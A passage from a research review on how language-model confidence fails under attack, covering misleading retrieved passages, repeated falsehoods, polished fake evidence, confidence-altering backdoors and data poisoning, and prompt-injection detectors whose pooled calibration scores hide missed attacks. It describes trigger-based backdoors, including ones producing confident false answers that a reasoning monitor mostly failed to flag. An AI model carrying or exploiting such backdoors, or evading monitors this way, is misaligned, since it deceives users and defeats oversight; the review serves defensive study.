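The existing methods tested met only two of these five conditions and mostly violated the other three. The conditions assume that the document is trustworthy. If an attacker planted the document, a model that becomes more confident when it adopts the document's answer will be confidently wrong, so even a method that met all five conditions would fail.

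### Mild and blatant errors

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how the size of an error affects whether a model accepts it. They collected 1,294 questions on topics such as drug doses, sports records and place names, each with a document containing the answer, and changed those answers by varying amounts. For one drug, the correct maximum daily dose was 30 mg. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

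Models were generally less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from their own. This is partly sensible, because an absurd figure is evidence that the whole document is unreliable. It also means that models are most likely to adopt small, plausible errors.

Models were also less likely to adopt the document's answer when they had assigned a high token probability to their own answer. The effect was modest, with each 10-point rise in that probability reducing the adoption rate by 1 to 4.5 percentage points across the six topics.

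Token probabilities measured with and without a document are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues found that the probabilities were spread almost evenly when models answered alone but bunched near the top when models had a document. Choosing between the answers given with and without the document by taking the one with the higher probability raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Ranking each probability against others measured under the same condition, then comparing the ranks, raised it to 75.4%, but GPT-4o then rejected correct documents more often.

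### Repeating a false sentence

In an early experiment, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024, *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*) put false statements directly in the prompt. They asked four models 1,000 trivia questions and kept the ones each model answered correctly. They then asked each model those questions again, adding a false sentence before each one, such as one naming Alfred Hitchcock as the director of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For comparison, they used a true but unrelated sentence about video recorders.

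They measured uncertainty in three ways. For an answer of $T$ tokens, let $p_t$ be the probability of the token the model wrote at position $t$, and $p_{t,i}$ the probability of the $i$-th likeliest candidate there:

$$\text{entropy} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_{t,i}\log p_{t,i},$$

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Bigr), \qquad \text{token probability} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t.$$

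Entropy is high when the probability is spread across several candidates. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has an average token probability of 0.85 and a perplexity of 1.18, where 1 would mean complete certainty.

When false information led a model to a wrong answer, its uncertainty rose by up to 56.6%. But when the prompt repeated the same falsehood, uncertainty about wrong answers fell by up to 52.8% compared with answers to prompts without the falsehood. The baseline for the second figure is somewhat unclear. If it consists of wrong answers, it includes few cases, because GPT-4o got only 1.3% of these questions wrong without false information. The direction of the effect is clearer, since all four models became steadily less uncertain about their wrong answers with more repetitions.

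Accuracy fell at the same time. The table shows the percentage of answers that were right.

| | No added sentence | Unrelated sentence | False sentence once | Twice | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2 | 91.4 | 78.1 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 57.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 86.6 | 51.6 | 35.2 | 28.7 | 26.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 82.9 | 73.4 | 35.9 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 15.8 |

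For anyone who uses uncertainty as a warning, the fall in uncertainty matters more than the initial rise. An adversary can choose how often a falsehood appears, and repeating it makes the attack both more effective and harder to catch by flagging uncertain answers. Unrelated sentences caused the highest uncertainty of all, so the warning would be stronger for harmless text than for a repeated lie. Fastowski and Kasneci conclude that uncertainty is not a suitable way to detect these attacks.

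Asking for the factually correct answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy after ten repetitions from 68.7% to 81.0%. It raised Mistral's and Llama's accuracy by less than four points. When models kept their right answers, average token probability stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 whatever sentence came first, so it gave little indication that the input had contradicted them.

### Confident errors from misleading passages

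Later work with longer passages found that even a single misleading text can produce confident errors. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) studied confabulations, which are fluent answers with no basis in fact. They used questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and Natural Questions, which comes from real web searches. Models answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the correct passage, and with a version that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to mislead.

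Their main measure, epistemic uncertainty, is meant to capture a lack of evidence. It uses the $K$ largest raw scores $a_k$ that the model computes before turning them into probabilities:

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}.$$

The uncertainty is 0.05 if the ten largest scores average 19 and 0.04 if they average 24. Adding the same positive amount to every score lowers this uncertainty but leaves the token probabilities unchanged.

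Correct passages fixed many wrong answers and lowered uncertainty. Misleading passages turned right answers into wrong ones, but uncertainty did not rise as it should have. Qwen2.5-7B became more confident, and Gemma 3 12B showed the strongest shift. Fanar 9B, a model built mainly for Arabic, changed only modestly in average uncertainty, but its scores clustered more tightly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, tested only on Natural Questions, was steadier. Since uncertainty fell with both true and false passages, it seems to depend more on whether the prompt contains an answer than on whether that answer is true.

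The prompt limits what this experiment can show about trust, because it instructed the models to answer only from the sources and, if the sources were insufficient, to say they didn't know. A model that repeated a false passage was therefore following instructions, and its low uncertainty may have applied only to what the passage contained.

Zhou and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was right. On TruthfulQA, the best classifier for each model had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for average log-probability. On TriviaQA, the advantage was at most 0.04. However, these tests apparently used ordinary questions without misleading passages, so they don't show how many of the confident errors caused by false documents the classifiers would catch.

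### True and false passages together

Retrieval systems usually supply several passages, which may contradict each other. Even ordinary documents can leave a model overconfident. When Llama 3 8B answered questions from Natural Questions with documents supplied, its token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.318, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *CalibraRL*).

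Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested stated confidence with controlled mixtures of passages. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write passages that supported a wrong answer, passages on the right topic that did not answer the question, and irrelevant passages. The table gives averages over four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B. The ranges show how those averages vary with the position of the true passage.

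| Passages in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| True passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| True passage and two on the same topic | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 |
| True passage and two irrelevant | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 |
| True passage and two false | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 |
| Irrelevant passages only | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| False passages only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

False passages did by far the most damage. On the two question sets for which Liu and colleagues compared average confidence, the answers changed when false passages were present, but confidence stayed about as high as with the true passage alone. With only false passages, wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. With only irrelevant passages, AUROC was 0.738, so confidence still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

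The contradiction between passages was often a reason for doubt. In one example, three passages named three different home planets for a character in *The Simpsons*. Llama's response noted the conflict but gave a false answer with 80% confidence. Following the false passages is easier to defend on yes-or-no questions, where two false passages support the same wrong answer and only one passage supports the right one. StrategyQA, the yes-or-no set, had the highest ECE in this condition, so part of the average comes from questions on which a reasonable reader might also have followed the majority.

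On a mixture of passage types, P(True), a token-based self-assessment, had a lower AUROC than stated confidence in all four models tested (0.434 against 0.605 in Llama, for instance). The order was the opposite in *Not One Belief*, where P(True) separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence after a user had applied pressure.

The effect of irrelevant text also varies. Liu and colleagues found that it raised average stated confidence in their tests. In *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in retrieval systems, adding ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones sharply reduced accuracy and certainty on two of three question sets. It had no such effect on the third, where the models already did well without documents.

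Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 2,000 examples that required judging each passage before stating confidence. This reduced Llama's ECE on the mixed test from 0.411 to 0.266, but accuracy fell by about 5 points. Under one of their rules, if any passage supports a wrong answer, the model ignores all the passages and relies on what it learned in training. This protects against planted text but discards good evidence when most passages are reliable.

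### Polished evidence for false claims

An adversary can also support a false statement with invented evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 4,800 false claims from real news articles and had GPT-4.1 write supporting evidence. One version of the evidence was the first drafts. For the other, the model repeatedly criticised and rewrote those drafts to make them more credible. The researchers then asked models to rate their belief in each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

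The claims had three levels of difficulty. Easy ones contained errors an average reader could recognise, while hard ones stayed close to the original article. The table shows average belief. The refined evidence had gone through three rounds of rewriting.

| | Easy, no evidence | Easy, refined | Hard, no evidence | Hard, draft | Hard, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.19 | 2.86 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
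| GPT-3.5 | 1.42 | 3.13 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.19 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.67 | 3.18 | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 1.28 | 3.00 | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 1.38 | 2.37 | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Wan and colleagues report that belief rose by an average of 93%, but percentages exaggerate changes on a scale that starts at 1. Belief in the hard claims rose by 1.3 to 2.0 points. Drafts of the evidence had little effect and made GPT-5 more sceptical of the hard claims, so the models responded to the quality of the evidence. Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more credulous, perhaps because it worked through the consequences of the evidence without questioning its source. Refined evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's replies to 800 requests for advice.

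Some of this trust was reasonable. Two misinformation experts, who were asked not to look anything up, gave a sample of the evidence an average credibility of 3.79 out of 5. The prompt also asked for belief "based on the provided evidence", which encouraged models to judge the claim by the evidence alone. A rating near 4 for a hard claim therefore isn't clearly a mistake. The easy claims are stronger evidence of misplaced trust, because GPT-5 almost completely rejected them without evidence but moved to near the middle of the scale once it had some. All the claims were false, so the experiment measures credulity rather than calibration.

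The same problem affects the proposed defence, in which a second model writes a warning about the likely intent behind the evidence. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, GPT-5's belief in the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. The reported tests used false claims, so they don't show how much the warnings would reduce belief in true ones.

### When the model had grounds for doubt

To separate reasonable trust in documents from error, an experiment needs to measure how a model answers without them and how it treats correct ones. *ClashEval* measures both, although it tested models from 2024.

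| | Adopted a wrong document when its own answer was right | Adopted a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted wrong ones about twice as often. Opus was therefore better at distinguishing correct documents from wrong ones, not just less likely to accept documents overall. Relying on documents was still a good general policy for GPT-4o, which answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one.

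In a separate run, adding four more documents per question reduced the rate at which GPT-4o adopted wrong answers from 58.2% to 38.3%, while the rate for right answers fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. Opus's rate fell by 5 points for wrong answers but by 12 points for right ones.

How often a model adopts a document's claims also depends on the operator's instructions. Wu and colleagues compared a prompt that required strict adherence to the document with one that invited the model to use its own judgement. With the looser prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often, and its choice depended more on its confidence in its own answer. A model that often adopts a document's claims under a strict prompt may therefore just be following the instruction, as may have happened in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

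Fastowski and Kasneci did not test true statements that could correct a model, so their results for a single false sentence don't show whether the model was gullible or was trusting the prompt in a way that is generally sensible. When they repeated the false sentence, GPT-4o's accuracy fell further, from 92.1% to 68.7%. Repetition adds no evidence, so this further fall was an error even if it was reasonable to trust the first copy.

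## Fine-tuning and hidden triggers that change confidence

Training changes the model itself, whereas a false statement in a document affects only the prompts that include it. An attacker might alter a developer's fine-tuning data or publish a doctored copy of an open model. Developers can also harm calibration accidentally, because most training rewards good answers regardless of whether the model's confidence in them is accurate.

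### A backdoor that makes a model look unsure

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, trained models to appear unsure whenever a prompt contained a chosen trigger, while trying to keep their answers the same. The attacker wants people to distrust a model that is working properly. The attacker needs a copy of the model and a set of ordinary questions, but does not need to know how the developer trained it.

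Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss in this attack has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \sum_{k} u_k \log\frac{u_k}{p_k} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model's option probabilities $p_k$ are from a nearly uniform target $u_k$ on questions that contain the trigger. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is small when the model still favours the answer it gave before the attack, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between this term and the sum. In the researchers' code, the target also gave slightly more probability to the answer they wanted to preserve.

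Suppose a model gives its top answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.033. With a target of 0.25 for every option, the divergence is 1.19. If fine-tuning lowers the top answer to 0.26 and raises the others to about 0.247, the divergence falls to 0.0003. The model still gives the same answer, but that answer's token probability is now barely above chance. A system that sends answers below 0.80 to a person for review would send this one unnecessarily.

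Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 2,000 general multiple-choice questions, half of which contained the trigger, and tested them on a separate dataset. They tried three kinds of trigger: a short inserted string, a small change to the phrase that asks for the answer, and instructions rewritten in Shakespearean English. They also tested the inserted string with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and on biomedical exam questions. The table shows the attack's success rate in percent.

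| | Inserted string | Changed phrase | Shakespearean style | String, step-by-step prompt | String, biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| Yi-34B | 97.2 | 96.4 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 93.5 |

These rates measure how often uncertainty rose, but not by how much. The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of the option probabilities and by conformal prediction, which produces a set of options meant to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. They counted any increase in entropy or set size as a success, and reported the lower of the two success rates. On the entropy measure, a fall in the top probability from 0.90 to 0.89 would count as much as a fall to 0.26.

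Mistral's 57.2% on biomedical questions may be little better than chance. A trigger that only disturbed the probabilities at random would raise the entropy on about half of the questions. The chance rate is lower for conformal prediction, where a prediction set that stays the same size counts as a failure, but the published results don't show which measure produced the 57.2%.

The attack also changed more answers than its description suggests. On general questions, the inserted string lowered Mistral's accuracy from 74.6% to 63.4% and Qwen2's from 60.0% to 53.2%, while Llama's and Yi's rose slightly. On the biomedical questions, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 49.0%. Some loss is expected, because when all the options have nearly the same probability, a tiny disturbance can change which one ranks highest. An operator could notice the larger drops by comparing accuracy with and without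 the trigger, but would first have to know the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues tested three defences, all on Mistral 7B with the inserted string. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%, perhaps because training on questions without the trigger did little to change the model's response to it. ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a text less probable, reduced the rate to 98%. Removing the 20% of the model's parameters closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%. The loose definition of success may make these defences look weaker than they are, because a defence that shrank the fall in confidence from 60 points to one point could still count as a complete failure.

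Detectors designed for other backdoors may miss one that flattens token probabilities. Most backdoors in language models make the model produce a fixed piece of text, and *ConfGuard* (2025) detects them by their unusually high token probabilities. Zeng and colleagues tested only the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers, so it is unknown whether their backdoor would also lower the percentage a model states or its confidence in longer answers.

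A model's owner may have a motive for a similar attack. Suppose a lender's system makes no decision whenever it is unsure. The lender could train it to be unsure about a particular group of applicants and turn them away without ever issuing a wrong decision. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that a neural network's parameters can encode false uncertainty for any chosen region of inputs while leaving its other outputs unchanged. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) demonstrates the method on a small model that predicts one number from another, not on a language model. After the attack, the model reported much greater uncertainty for inputs between −3 and −2. The attack needs no inserted trigger, because belonging to the chosen group is enough.

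### Backdoors that produce confident wrong answers

An attacker who wants people to accept a wrong answer needs the model to be confident in it. Training can produce that confidence even when the training data contain no references to confidence.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors that other researchers had published for work on lie detection. Those researchers had trained models to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the user's message contained a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Asad and colleagues asked the models how likely each answer was to be correct, using ten categories that they converted to numbers between 0 and 1. They kept six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger, those in which the backdoor clearly worked and the model reliably reported its confidence. The AUROC column shows how well stated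 confidence separated false answers given with the trigger from right answers given without it.

| Model and trigger | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Mean stated confidence in false answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, female name | 97.0% | 6.0% | 0.866 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B, female name | 97.5% | 51.5% | 0.844 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B, timestamp | 97.0% | 20.0% | 0.604 | 0.81 |
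| Llama 3.3 70B, timestamp | 96.5% | 3.5% | 0.575 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, greeting | 94.5% | 27.5% | 0.548 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, greeting | 95.5% | 40.5% | 0.448 | 0.85 |

Confidence checks can't detect the false answers caused by the backdoor in the top row. Qwen2.5-72B's stated confidence averaged 0.889 in its right answers without the trigger and 0.866 in its false answers with it. Average token probability separated the two no better (AUROC 0.45). With the trigger present, the model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by roughly 80 percentage points, but a test without the trigger would have shown slight underconfidence, if anything.

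In the other five combinations, false answers had lower confidence on average, and token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.98. The result also differed between two backdoors in the same base model, so model size does not explain it. Asad and colleagues did not establish why one backdoor removed the difference in confidence while the others only reduced it.

A model instructed to lie can still report that its answer is probably false. Three other models that were told to give false answers stated an average confidence of only 0.05 to 0.12 that those answers were true. Training on false answers, by contrast, seems to change what a model reports as true. GPT-5-Nano checked the backdoored models' reasoning for deception and flagged only 11% to 25% of their false answers, because the reasoning usually treated the false answer as correct.

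The wording of a confidence question also matters after fine-tuning, because training can change a model's answers to one version and barely affect its answers to another. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which included a confidence figure. They then asked the model how likely its answers were to be true and, separately, how firmly it could defend them if challenged. On two benchmarks of deceptive behaviour, its average score on the question about defending answers rose by about 0.10, while its score on the question about truth hardly changed.

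False training data can also change a model's answers permanently, without a trigger. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued pre-training models of several sizes on text that contained false facts, such as the claim that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. The models preferred the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases when 10% of the data was poisoned, in 27% to 33% when half was poisoned, and in more than 55% when at least 90% was poisoned. A model's preference often stayed stable for a long stretch of training and then switched abruptly, so a developer watching for a gradual loss of confidence in the right answer might get little warning.

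### Side effects of ordinary post-training

Developers turn a raw model into an assistant through post-training. This includes fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to make the model's better answers more likely. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions was worse after post-training than before. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar decline in Anthropic's assistant model a year earlier, though a simple temperature adjustment largely repaired it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the GPT-4 comparison as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even as it improves accuracy.

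Later researchers have proposed several causes. Training on human preferences usually uses a separate reward model to score answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises work that found these reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right, which teaches the assistant to sound sure. Another explanation is that optimising for the preferred answer puts too much probability on one answer and too little on alternatives that may also be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Training for a high benchmark score therefore encourages the model to guess.

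Much recent reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics, instead of relying on human preferences. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition problems from 2024. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence scores varied less between answers. Its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, measured with a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. In describing this test, they don't specify whether they used stated confidence or token probabilities.

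A reward for correctness alone gives the model no reason to keep any probability on answers that the checker rejects. Spreading all the probability over several correct answers earns the same reward as putting it all on one, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they argue that putting it all on one is the best strategy. With either strategy, the model can learn to be nearly certain on its training problems, and it may stay nearly certain on later problems that it gets wrong.

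Some of the damage comes from a detail of the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards $r_i$. It makes an answer more likely in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that dividing by the standard deviation can make a model overconfident even when the reward is designed to encourage accurate probabilities.

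Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and the model samples two predictions, 70% and 90%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If the event happens, the 90% prediction scores 0.25 higher than the 70% prediction. If it doesn't, the 90% prediction scores 1.10 lower. On average the 90% prediction scores lower by 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.15, as it should, because 70% is the true probability. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the gap equal to 2 whether or not the event happens. The 90% prediction then scores higher on average by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.8, because it scores higher more often and its larger losses no longer count for more. The same calculation would favour 99% over 90%.

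Bereket and Leskovec tested this by training Qwen3-4B to predict, as a percentage, whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The model's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.292 after training with standard GRPO and 0.036 after training with GRPO without the division. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave 0.038 and 0.040. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference in calibration. AUROC was slightly lower with standard GRPO, at 0.69 compared with 0.72.

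These outcomes are partly random, unlike the answers to mathematics problems, and the model's output was itself a probability. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning does not have to ruin calibration, but it doesn't explain all the overconfidence that researchers have found in reasoning models.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared three methods of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data, which came from seven tasks, including general knowledge, arithmetic and news classification. The methods were supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers; GRPO; and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen label or, for open-ended answers, with a yes-or-no version of P(True).

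| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both methods improved ECE compared with the starting model, and only DPO reduced AUROC. They attribute the better ECE to higher accuracy. That probably explains most of GRPO's improvement, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. With DPO, ECE fell by 4.6 points but accuracy rose by only 3.1, so the model's confidence must have changed too.

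The developer had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment could not show the effect of a first round of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning clearly worked best, but the researchers tested each model only on the kinds of task they had trained it on.

Results on discrimination are mixed as well. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that discrimination steadily worsened during GRPO in mathematics models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, even as accuracy improved. Xie and colleagues found almost no change after GRPO. The effect of post-training thus depends on the algorithm, the model and the measure of confidence, so the 2023 GPT-4 comparison is a poor guide to any particular current model. Several groups have tried to prevent the damage by adding calibration to the reward.

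### Rewarding a model for agreeing

Rewarding sycophancy could damage a model's calibration, whether or not anyone intends it to. If people reward a model for agreeing with them, it might learn to be confident in whatever they say. Sahoo (2026) tested a deliberately exaggerated version of this idea in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* but, despite the paper's title, found no clear effect.

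Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions, each with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward was 1 for agreeing with the suggestion, −1 for disagreeing and 0.2 for doing neither, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". For comparison, Sahoo fine-tuned another copy on the right answers. All the models then answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, with no user suggestions, and Sahoo measured confidence from the token probabilities of the answer letters.

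| | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Trained on right answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The model rewarded for agreeing had an ECE 0.006 higher than the starting model's (p = 0.38). A difference at least this large would be common even if the training had no effect on calibration. Sahoo acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, but describes it as "consistent directional calibration degradation". With a single training run and such a small difference, the direction could easily be due to chance.

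Sahoo also argues that the training did lasting damage, because after recalibration the model rewarded for agreeing had a higher ECE than the one trained on right answers (0.042 against 0.037). But the recalibrated starting model had an ECE of 0.060, so by the same reasoning the sycophancy training would have helped calibration. With 800 questions, the differences are again too small to support either conclusion.

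The experiment doesn't show that such training is harmless, either. Sahoo doesn't report how often the model agreed with wrong answers after training. Before training, it corrected the user in two of the three examples Sahoo checked. The suggested answers were right answers to other questions, so some were absurd, such as naming the actor Keanu Reeves as the painter of *The Dance Class*. If the model rarely agreed during training, it rarely earned the reward for agreeing and may never have become sycophantic. The test also didn't measure the confidence the model expresses in words or include conversations where a user suggests an answer, the two places where damage was most likely to appear.

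A larger test would first have to confirm that the training made the model agree more often. It would then have to cover several training runs and more than one model, and measure both stated confidence and token probability with and without a user's suggestion. Sahoo proposes longer training or direct fine-tuning on agreeable replies to produce a stronger effect.

It would also need many more questions. Sahoo estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.006. The published intervals suggest that this estimate is too low if the analysis treats the models' results as independent, as Sahoo's did. They imply a standard error of about 0.019 for the difference between two models, which would have to fall to about 0.002. That would take more than 70,000 questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Comparing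 the models question by question would take far fewer, because they all answered the same questions and much of the random variation would cancel out.

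## Whether calibration on ordinary tests predicts calibration under attack

A calibration score is an average over the questions in a test, so an operator can use it to predict how well calibrated the model will be on similar questions. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), for instance, adjusted confidence scores on one part of the MMLU benchmark and reports about the same expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out questions. But adversaries need not supply similar questions. They choose which questions come up and what text surrounds them, and they will prefer the cases where the model does worst.

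An ordinary benchmark cannot rule out calibration failures under attack, because its questions contain no added false statements. Two models could give identical answers with identical confidence to every question, yet behave differently when someone adds a false statement. The backdoored Qwen2.5-72B in the previous section is an extreme example, since its calibration failed only when the trigger was present.

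Most models have no backdoor, though, and whatever makes a model well calibrated on ordinary questions might also help it stay calibrated under attack. Finding out requires testing real models.

### How a pooled score hides attacks

Suppose an adversary attacks a share $a$ of the inputs to a system. If one computes the ECE over all inputs together, using the same bins throughout, then

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \le (1-a)\,\text{ECE}_{\text{ordinary}} + a\,\text{ECE}_{\text{attacked}}.$$

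If 1% of inputs are attacked, and the calibration error is 0.80 on those inputs and 0.03 on the rest, the pooled ECE is at most 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.03, or about 0.038. An operator would see ECE rise from 0.03 to at most 0.038, a smaller change than many of the differences between good models on the same benchmark. A user whose questions all fall within the attacked 1% would face a calibration error of 0.80.

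The formula gives only an upper limit because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence. Of these, 990 are ordinary, and 83% of those are right, so the model is slightly underconfident on them, with an ECE of 0.03. If the other ten are attacked and all wrong, the share of right answers in the bin falls to 82.2%. This is closer to 80%, so the attack lowers the pooled ECE to 0.022.

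An adversary who picks targets carefully can do a lot of damage while the average hardly changes. Hu and Su (2026) tested this in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, using the method from the previous section that gives a set of all options above a cut-off probability. Coverage is the share of these sets that contain the right answer, and the target here was 90%.

The researchers averaged the token probabilities of four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and set the cut-off on questions the models answered alone. They then added an invented conversation in which six other participants gave the same wrong answer. One simulated attacker first sent ordinary queries, then targeted the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident. The attacker didn't need to know the right answers to do this. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell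 only from 90.1% to 86.0%. Attacking a random 10% would have lowered coverage on the attacked questions by 14.3 points, about a third as much.

### Detectors that miss attacks with near certainty

The clearest measured example of a reassuring pooled score comes from prompt-injection detectors, classifiers that read a text before a language model does and estimate the probability that it contains planted instructions. They do not answer questions or state confidence in words. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors, including two Prompt-Guard-2 models from Meta with 86 million and 22 million parameters.

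Biswas compared the usual pooled ECE with an error computed on true attacks alone. Every attack should ideally get a probability of 1, so this second error is 1 minus the average probability the detector gave them. The table shows the results for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 detector. "Harmful" instructions insert scams or misinformation, while "hijacking" ones change the model's task, for example by making it reply in another language. I calculated the fourth column by multiplying the attack share by the error on attacks.

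| Test | Attacks as share of inputs | Error on attacks | Share × error | Pooled ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 39.7% | 0.766 | 0.304 | 0.302 | 0.942 |
| Harmful instructions in documents | 7.2% | 0.907 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.894 |
| Hijacking instructions in documents | 16.2% | 0.997 | 0.161 | 0.159 | 0.625 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 49.9% | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.993 |

On harmful instructions in documents, the detector had a pooled ECE of 0.062, which looks good, but an error of 0.907 on the attacks. The pooled figure is almost exactly the attack share multiplied by the error on attacks, so it mostly reflects how many attacks the test included. This is why the detector appears far better calibrated on these documents than on direct prompts, although it gave the attacks in the documents lower probabilities than it gave the direct ones. Biswas also proves more generally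 that if a detector confidently misses $m$ attacks among $N$ inputs, those misses can add at most $m/N$ to the pooled ECE, a bound that shrinks towards zero as harmless inputs are added.

The 0.907 largely measures failure to recognise attacks, so it is not a calibration error in the usual sense. It is calculated on attacks alone, and whether a text is an attack is what the detector has to predict. A detector that gave all 838 inputs in that test a 7.2% probability of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated, with a pooled ECE of zero, but its error on the attacks would still be 0.93. This problem does not arise for a model answering questions, because the prediction there is whether the answer is right, and the attack is part of the input.

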